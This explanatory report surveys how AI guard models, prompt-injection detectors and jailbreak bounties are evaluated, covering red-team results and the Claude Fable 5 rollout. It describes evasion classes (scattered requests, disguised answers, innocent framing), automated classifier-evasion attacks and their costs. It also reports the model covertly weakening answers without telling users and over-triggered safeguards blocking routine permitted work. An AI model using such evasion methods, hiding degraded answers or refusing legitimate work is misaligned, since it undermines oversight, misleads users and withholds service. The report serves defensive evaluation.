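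### Young's test of ten guards

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts spanning 21 attack categories. The guards came from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, plus one community version of Llama Guard. Public collections supplied 1,300 of the prompts, including 500 ordinary conversations. Young wrote the other 145, many of which put a request in a professional setting such as academic research or a corporate security test. (The study's list of sources adds up to 1,545. The stated total fits if one leaves out JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts.)

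| Guard | Accuracy, all prompts | Harmful caught | Harmless passed | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.0% | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 55.5% | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

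A guard that blocked every prompt would have scored 64.7% overall, because 935 of the 1,445 prompts were harmful. Seven of the ten guards scored lower.

Young's main finding is that the best guard's score fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. But about 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guard that misses most harmful prompts will score worse on the new group even if it handles both groups equally well.

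Young's totals are detailed enough to correct for this. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21–22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its apparent 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, however, caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, a real drop that needs an explanation.

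Young suggests contamination, meaning that the public prompts, or close copies of them, were in the guard's training data. The study can't prove this, as Young acknowledges, because the new prompts are also harder. The public prompts tend to state the harm openly, while the new ones present it as part of a plausible job. Separating the effects of novelty and difficulty would require new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones, and the study has few.

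The labels are a bigger worry. Young's examples of attacks include a customer who asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died, and a researcher who asks how a company would detect a disinformation campaign. The "boundary" category includes a question about which household chemicals one should never mix. Young counted 87.8% of the guards' verdicts in that category as failures to block a harmful prompt, but many people would want that question answered. The labellers agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance), so they shared a standard, but the guards' makers may have trained for a different one.

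Sample size explains little of the overall 57-point drop, since the margin of error on 145 prompts is about 8 percentage points. Sample size matters more for the separate categories, several of which have only ten prompts. Young also based the new prompts on attacks that seemed likely to succeed, so they are not a random sample of what attackers send.

The instructions given to a guard can also change its score. When Young tried seven prompt templates, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard-8B's barely changed. In 13.6% of cases, NVIDIA's guard answered the prompt at length instead of classifying it, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. Young attributes this to weak safety training, but an unsuitable template could have contributed.

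### Memorised prompts and familiar formats

*Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports contamination in a public benchmark. The developers found 899 of the benchmark's 900 test items in their own training data, so they dropped it. Few developers publish checks for contamination, and outsiders usually can't run them because the training data is secret.

It is less clear how much contamination inflates a score. HiveTrace, the maker of HiveTraceGuard-Pro, found that 21.3% of the prompts in one English benchmark overlapped with its training data. Removing the exact matches changed the guard's F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230. But the remaining prompts came from the same source as prompts in the training data, and a shared source may inflate the score more than exact matches do.

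*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how well linear probes work on unfamiliar datasets, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. The usual test trains the probe on some prompts from each dataset and tests it on others. Fomin also tested probes on whole datasets left out of training. The AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on the left-out datasets. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

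This can happen even if no test prompt leaks into the training data. Many of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier can get the right answer by recognising the dataset. A corporate email archive, for example, looks nothing like a jailbreak collection. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Dataset recognition seems to explain Qwen3Guard's drop at least as well as memorised prompts do, and it is worse for the defender because deleting duplicates won't fix it.

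### Comparisons from 2026

Labelled tests are most useful for finding out what each guard covers. Fomin compared Meta's two products by type of attack and found that they are suited to different attacks, which a single average would hide. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 15.2% of attempts to extract hidden information. Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.7% of plain harmful requests, 48.5% of jailbreaks and 100% of extraction attempts. The false-alarm rates were 3.0% for Llama Guard and 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2.

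A prompt screen can look broken when it is tested on prompts it wasn't built to detect. ProtectAI built its detector to find prompt injections, not harmful requests like those in JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* (2026), which presents a rival detector, reports that ProtectAI's detector scored a perfect F1 on a set overlapping with public data and zero on JailbreakBench's requests. It treats the second score as a failure on newer attacks.

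HiveTrace measured both error rates for current guards on Russian requests, first plain and then disguised by changes such as inserted symbols or odd capitals. HiveTrace wrote this test set and used it while developing its own guard, so the lead of that guard deserves little weight.

| Guard | Plain: harmful caught | Plain: harmless passed | Disguised: harmful caught | Disguised: harmless passed |
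|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTrace's own guard | 95% | 98% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 92% | 97% | 85% | 95% |
| SingGuard 2B | 88% | 99% | 76% | 96% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 87% | 96% | 76% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 62% | 93% | 84% | 76% |

Llama Guard 4 caught more of the harmful requests when they were disguised, but the share of harmless requests it flagged also rose, from 7% to 24%. It was probably reacting in part to the garbled text itself, so the higher detection rate alone doesn't show that disguise helps the defender.

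HiveTrace also ran 4,417 injection attempts in both English and Russian. Llama Guard 4 caught 66% of the English versions and 53% of the Russian ones, while Qwen3Guard 8B caught 83% in English and 90% in Russian. The items are translations of one another, so this is decent evidence that the gap comes from language and that its direction depends on the guard.

In *Exstill* (2026), developers again tested their own product, using 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks and covering six languages. They report that their larger guard nearly matched Qwen3Guard 4B at finding harm and flagged 9.8% of one group of harmless items, compared with 17.8% to 29.2% for Qwen3Guard's two versions and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Llama Guard 4 trailed the developers' guard by 13 to 15 F1 points in English and by more in the other languages.

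Even careful developers can get misleading results when they test their own guards. HiveTrace set aside one collection until its guard was finished. The guard then flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies in that collection, or 56%, compared with 4% on a set used during development. To its credit, HiveTrace published this result and also reported that its guard ranked third of 35 overall but fifth without HiveTrace's own test sets.

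### Prompt-injection detectors

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, evaluated fifteen prompt-injection detectors built by others. The main tests used output from an AI agent's tools, such as a calendar or a bank's records. To get outputs known to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a language model. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the calls and labelled any output that changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and code.

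For the detection rates in the table below, Liu set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate. The last column uses the default threshold and counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any harmless output the task needs.

| Detector | Caught, BIPIA | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
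| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

A team choosing a screen by its BIPIA results would pick PIGuard, which misses almost all the attacks in AgentDojo. PIGuard also gave its highest possible danger score to a message confirming a password update. False alarms add up quickly in AgentDojo because one task may need several outputs. ProtectAI's second version flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

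PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could check it for contamination, which Young could not do. The data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs but none of the attacks in Liu's main test. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of those containing attacks it hadn't. Having seen an attack's text did not help when the surrounding format was new. Horizon-Labs's training data shared no attacks with the benchmarks in Liu's search, but it did include agent-style inputs. This fits Fomin's results and suggests that buyers should ask what kind of text a detector was trained on before asking for its score.

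General guard models miss many prompt injections. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), at a false alarm rate of about 10%, Llama Guard 4 caught 49% of injections and Qwen3Guard caught 24%.

### From a test set to live traffic

Suppose two guards each score 95% accuracy on a test set that is half harmful. The first catches 99% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 9% of harmless ones, while the second catches 91% and wrongly flags 1%. On a live service with a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful, the first would catch 99 and wrongly flag about 90,000, while the second would catch 91 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Most operators would care a lot about that difference, but they couldn't see it from the accuracy scores. Accuracy also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful, so a guard that never flagged anything would score 50% on the test and 99.99% on the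 live service.

Reporting detection at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, as Liu does, avoids this problem. The harmless examples in the test must still resemble the service's own traffic, because false-alarm rates vary with the kind of text. ProtectAI's second version flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs.

Fixed prompts limit these tests at any threshold. A real attacker who gets blocked can reword the request and try again, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds. Even rewording that isn't tailored to the guard can make it miss far more requests. In a separate run, HiveTrace's guard missed 4.1% of plain harmful requests and 30.7% of informally reworded ones.

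## Tests of prompt screens against people trying to break them

In red-teaming, people or programs attack a defence and adjust their approach as they go. The results are therefore closer to what a determined attacker could achieve than a score on a fixed set of prompts. They are also harder to interpret, because they depend on who attacked, for how long and for what reward.

### How a jailbreak bounty works

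Anthropic tests its classifiers partly through bounties, which pay outsiders for breaking a system. Participants get access to a guarded model and a list of harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward goes to a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on the whole list. A universal jailbreak is more worrying than a trick that works once, because someone trying to build a weapon would have many questions.

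A model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer, so Cunningham and colleagues compare each reply with the answers a model gives without safeguards. A language model turns these unguarded answers into a marking scheme that lists the details a good answer contains, and separate calls to a language model mark the reply against it. The reply counts as harmful if it scores at least half as much as the unguarded answer. This tests detail reasonably well, but not accuracy, since a mistake in the unguarded answer could end up in the marking scheme.

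Independent testers also look for universal jailbreaks, but use different cut-offs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covers two years of its testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit.

| Test | Questions | What counts as universal |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 bounty | 10 | Detailed answers to all 10 |
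| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | 8 | All 8, each at half the unguarded score or better |
| Timm and colleagues, 2026 | 72 in each domain | At least 54 of the 72 in one domain |
| UK AI Security Institute | A range of malicious requests | Reliable answers, nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's |

Cunningham and colleagues also count "high-risk vulnerabilities", in which one jailbreak gets harmful answers to at least six of the eight questions. A system can therefore have several high-risk vulnerabilities without having a universal jailbreak.

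### Anthropic's bounties

In the first bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000, and nobody found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and building an unbreakable screen is much easier if it can block nearly anything suspicious.

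Anthropic then built a version that refused fewer harmless requests. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, the success rate was 86% against the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers in place. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants together spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

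Two features of this demonstration helped the attackers. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when on a live service it could have investigated suspicious users and patched the weaknesses they found. But a real attacker can continue for more than a week. All four complete passes came on the last two days, so a longer contest would probably have produced more.

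The 2026 paper compares the four systems described earlier, each of which faced its own bounty campaign.

| System | Queries | Serious breaches | Breaches per 100,000 queries | Jailbreaks that answered all 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cascade with a small model first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
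| Cascade with a probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, the cascade with a probe. The one serious breach took 30 hours to find. On the oldest system, four jailbreaks got answers to every question, and participants reported that these took an average of 27 hours. The one jailbreak that got answers to every question on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

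### Whether the counts show an improvement

The exchange classifier's breach rate is about half that of the separate classifiers, but it is based on only two breaches, so luck could easily explain the difference. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries sent to the two systems, or 24.5%. If both systems were equally easy to break, we would expect between three and four of the 15 breaches to be of the exchange classifier, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 25%. A 95% confidence interval for its breach rate runs from about a twentieth of the separate classifiers' rate to about twice that rate.

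The same calculation gives about 11% for the cascade with a small model and 15% for the cascade with a probe. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 breaches in 993,000 queries, and if they were no better than the old one, a split this favourable to them would occur about 4% of the time. So the newer designs as a group are probably harder to break, but there isn't enough data to rank them against each other.

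Even the 4% figure implies too much certainty, because the calculation treats every query as an independent attempt. But one talented participant may send thousands of queries and find several of the breaches, and a campaign that happens to attract that person will show worse results.

The campaigns differed in other ways. For the two cascades, Anthropic gave participants earlier questions with their marking schemes and raised the top reward to $35,000, which should have made breaches more likely. But it also replaced four of the eight questions and cut the rewards for jailbreaks that answered only some of them, which may have discouraged people from working on partial breaches. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

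Comparing classifiers on recorded attacks avoids most of these problems, because every classifier faces the same material. Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The best version of the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a classifier that uses much more compute. This method is more precise than counting breaches, but it shares the weakness of any fixed test set, because the people who wrote the attacks weren't trying to beat the probe.

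No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered on the cascade with a small model. The paper's most important qualification, given in a footnote, is that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the table therefore counts only what bounty participants found, not all the universal jailbreaks that exist.

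### Three classes of evasion

Most successful attacks fall into three classes, which attackers often combine. Reconstruction attacks scatter the request through harmless text, and obfuscation attacks have the model disguise its answer. These two classes led Anthropic to adopt exchange classifiers. The third class, innocent framing, presents the request as fiction, role-play or legitimate work. Exchange classifiers help less against framing, because the harmful content may be easy to see and the dispute is about its purpose.

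Anthropic's current classifiers block most of the attacks the company already knows about. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks from bounties, expert red-teamers and published research to 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models, then checked the exchanges with the latest classifier. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past it. Some elaborate disguises succeeded 52% to 92% of the time, and an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute succeeded 92% to 100% of the time. With only 25 prompts, 92% is 23 successes, so small differences between the best attacks mean little.

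### The cost in answer quality

Getting past a screen can make the answer worse, because the model has to deal with the disguise as well as the question. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks on Claude Opus 4, using GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under the first attack and to 49% under the second. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second.

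Two attacks on one model can't establish that every jailbreak does this much damage, and the difference between them already suggested that attackers could find less damaging methods. If every jailbreak did this much damage, a provider could take some comfort, because an attacker who got through would receive bad chemistry advice and might not know which parts were wrong.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much their 28 jailbreaks lowered models' accuracy on five science tests. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as an attacker would. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. The Institute's automated attack lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%, and versions of the attack that were better at fooling the classifier did not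 lower it more than other versions.

Part of the explanation is that stronger models are better at decoding disguised text. Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. This is a problem for a cascade like Anthropic's, whose second stage is a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, because the model it protects may be able to decode a conversation that the classifier can't. But the classifier can learn to treat coded exchanges as suspicious and block some of them without decoding them, which may be why so many of the disguises failed.

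Jailbreaks still reduce accuracy on some tasks, by an average of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment on a task in which the model had to act over many steps, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%. The multiple-choice tests may also understate the damage to the answers an attacker needs, because choosing the right option is easier than writing a procedure that works. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise companies not to rely on lost quality in a safety case, the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to release. That seems right, because the most capable models lose the least quality, and a breach matters most for those models.

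### FAR.AI's leaderboard

A company that runs its own bounty chooses the questions, the rules and what to publish, and usually tests only its own models. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested flagship models from four companies, using the same set of attacks on each. It collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources. A program generated 1,000 random combinations of them, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

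Testing every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have been too expensive, so Timm and colleagues worked in stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination that worked on at least half of the eight went on to 24 new requests, and one that worked on at least half of those went on to all 72 in the domain. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

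| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The difference between the top and bottom halves of this table is far too large to be luck, and it matters in practice because an attacker who fails with one company's model can try another's. The expert's choices mattered as well. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with about 2% of random combinations drawn from the same techniques.

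These results don't separate a model's own refusals from a prompt screen's blocks, so we can't tell from the table how good any company's screen is by itself.

FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand and found that the automatic graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. This makes the 75% cut-off stricter than it looks. At these error rates, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the cut-off.

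In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time might score only 67%. That may help explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, but it can't be the full explanation, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3.

### What the $14,200 means

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average cost is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search found none for the other two models, so Timm and colleagues instead calculated the lowest cost compatible with that result.

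Suppose a share *r* of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that none of 1,000 chosen at random works is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *r* is about 0.003. So after 1,000 failures we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. An attacker choosing at random would then need to try at least 1/0.003, or about 333, combinations on average to find one that works.

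Timm and colleagues multiply the number of combinations by the expected cost of testing each one, which gives about $14,200. They assume the attacker saves money by first trying each combination on eight requests and running the full test of about 100 requests only if the combination seems promising.

This figure is a lower bound on the average cost. FAR.AI describes it as the least that an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, but a lucky attacker could spend less. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, someone who spent a tenth of the money would have about a 10% chance of finding one.

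The figure is also the same in every case where random search found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It mainly reflects the size of the test, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether the true cost for either is $15,000 or $15 million.

Comparing $58 with $14,200 exaggerates the gap, because the two numbers were calculated differently. The method behind the $14,200 bound also includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, and it treats near-duplicates as partly the same discovery. By that method, finding a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, again leaving out biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's public summary, gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, while the fuller method gives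 $206. The ranking is the same under the fuller method, and the bound is still roughly 70 to 140 times the cost for Grok 4.5.

These figures cover only part of the price of an attack. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and exclude the cost of replacing accounts that a provider closes. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

The most serious omission is adaptive attacks, which use a model's responses to improve the next attempt. FAR.AI excluded them because running them against every model and request would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, for which the leaderboard gives only a lower bound. Fable 5 is a reason for caution, since the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the American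 government had restricted it in June 2026 over a cybersecurity jailbreak.

### The AI Security Institute's experts

The UK AI Security Institute's red team adapts its attacks to the model, and companies cooperate with the team. By December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

Some systems have become harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier one, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new jailbreak.

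This compares two models in one of the best-defended areas, so it doesn't show a general rate of progress. The Institute found that some other recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Protection also varied within a single model by type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the same work, the speaker says one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse. The Institute generally found it much easier to get past safeguards for other kinds of harmful request, because companies often build their extra classifiers for one subject.

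The Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how hard it is to trick. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The Institute attributes the improvements mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. FAR.AI's results fit this, since all four models it tested were their makers' flagships.

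Later tests have focused on cybersecurity. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the Institute's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's latest ChatGPT model after about six hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the team's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

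OpenAI did far more of its own testing on its next model, using more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, according to *GPT-5.6*, the safety report published with the model. The Institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. According to a summary of the report by the security vendor Penligent, these jailbreaks worked for long hacking tasks and didn't seem to make the model any worse at them. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

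FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, in cybersecurity or any other area. These results are compatible with the Institute's, partly because the Institute attacked some versions before OpenAI had patched them, but probably mainly because the attackers differed. Ready-made techniques no longer work reliably on the best-defended models, while a skilled team that can study a model's responses has needed hours or days to break them. That much work would not stop a well-funded group, but it might stop an amateur, and the Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

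Automation could narrow the gap between experts and amateurs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports an automated attack that got past Anthropic's classifiers with about 660,000 queries, costing about $330. The attack took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary account that kept triggering the classifiers would probably have lost access long before the attack succeeded. The Institute therefore recommends that providers also monitor traffic across many requests.

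## Prompt screens in public service

Almost everyone whose prompts are screened on a public service is a customer with an ordinary request. The provider can easily count the requests that the screen flags, but checking how many of those flags are correct takes far more work. The count also excludes any misuse that the screen misses.

### What a live flag rate measures

Anthropic has published flag rates of 0.38% for its 2025 weapons classifiers and 0.05% for its 2026 ones. The two rates measure different things, so they don't establish a sevenfold improvement. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Cunningham and colleagues counted single queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. A conversation can contain many queries, so the same screen will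 usually have a higher flag rate per conversation than per query.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a fairer comparison. They rebuilt the older design, with separate checks on prompts and replies, and it flagged 0.073% of live traffic. The newest system flags about a third less than that, a much smaller drop than the apparent sevenfold fall from 0.38%. Much of that apparent fall probably comes from stricter limits on false alarms and from the change in what Anthropic counted. The two designs in between flagged less than the newest system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

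The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which a screen scores real requests but the results don't affect users. This is a good way to learn how much traffic a screen will flag and what it will cost to run. It also gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, because a screen that flags 0.05% of all traffic can't be wrongly flagging much more than 0.05% of harmless traffic.

Providers can learn almost nothing about missed misuse from a shadow deployment. The hypothetical service in the first section, with 100 harmful exchanges among 10 million, had a flag rate of 0.051%. If its detector had caught none of the 100 instead of 95, the flag rate would have been 0.050%. Reading unflagged traffic at random would hardly help, since a reviewer would have to read about two million exchanges to find one of the five that the detector missed. Providers therefore depend on attacks by testers to estimate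 the detection rate.

A silent screen also can't show how people react to being blocked. Once blocking starts, honest users reword their requests and try again, and attackers learn from each block what to change.

### Claude Fable 5, June to August 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader classifiers than it had used before. Until then it had kept models this strong from the public because they were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with a wide safety margin and fallback to the weaker Opus 4.8, and gave a small group of vetted partners Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

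The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic wrote at the launch that it was no longer certain this was enough. In one test, its new models were better than specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had no classifier that could separate the two uses well, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It later said the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months.

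Press reports differ on how often users met a fallback. The figure to use for all topics together is from the launch post, which says the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Noqta (2026), a technology site, gives 0.05% of tasks, but only for a separate limit on requests about building advanced AI models. Even that figure seems wrong, since Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports Anthropic's own estimate for that limit as roughly 0.03% of traffic.

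The fallback rate averaged under 5%, but some work was affected much more. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Silicon Canals complained that the model couldn't explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) without switching to the weaker model. The software engineer Osmani lost access to Fable 5 over a statistics calculator for clinical trials, and Noqta mentions a researcher who triggered a fallback by typing "Hello".

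People share stories like these because they are absurd, so the stories are weak evidence of how common such errors were. But Anthropic had predicted false alarms and didn't deny that they happened. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The limit on AI development drew the angriest complaints because users couldn't see it. When Fable 5 detected a request covered by this limit, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. The stated reason in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) was that the model might help other developers build equally risky systems without equally strong safeguards. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secrecy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised within two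 days and made these requests fall back visibly to an Opus model, as in the other categories.

Providers have a good reason to hide a safeguard, since an attacker who sees a block knows that the last attempt failed. But a user who doesn't know about a block can't report it as a mistake, so the provider loses much of its information about false alarms. Hidden limits also make independent tests of a model unreliable.

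A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that the hacker had only bypassed the model's own refusals, which doesn't disable the separate classifiers. It added that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information.

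The two sides disagreed partly over the meaning of "jailbreak". Getting a model to drop a refusal is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't breach the prompt screen unless the answer contains content the screen should have blocked. Anthropic also said a review of recent usage had found no successful evasion that produced dangerous content. That is weak evidence, because a review can miss the same misuse that the classifiers missed.

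Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

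Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and every model Anthropic tried could write the one exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, its small, older model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only reached into the safety margin. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the results.

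Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, and attackers may find variations that work better. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work, blocking the technique did very little to hinder attackers. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often, which interrupts programmers during routine coding and debugging.

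It did help bring the model back. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". But It-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes complaints on Reddit and elsewhere that the filters were blocking many software tasks.

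On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with the narrower one described earlier, and biology fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. Either the requests it no longer diverts were all acceptable under Anthropic's revised rules, or the new classifier misses some that it should catch. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no detection rate.

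False alarms have been harder to fix in cybersecurity. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists biology, distillation and advanced AI development, but not cybersecurity, as the categories with the fewest false alarms.

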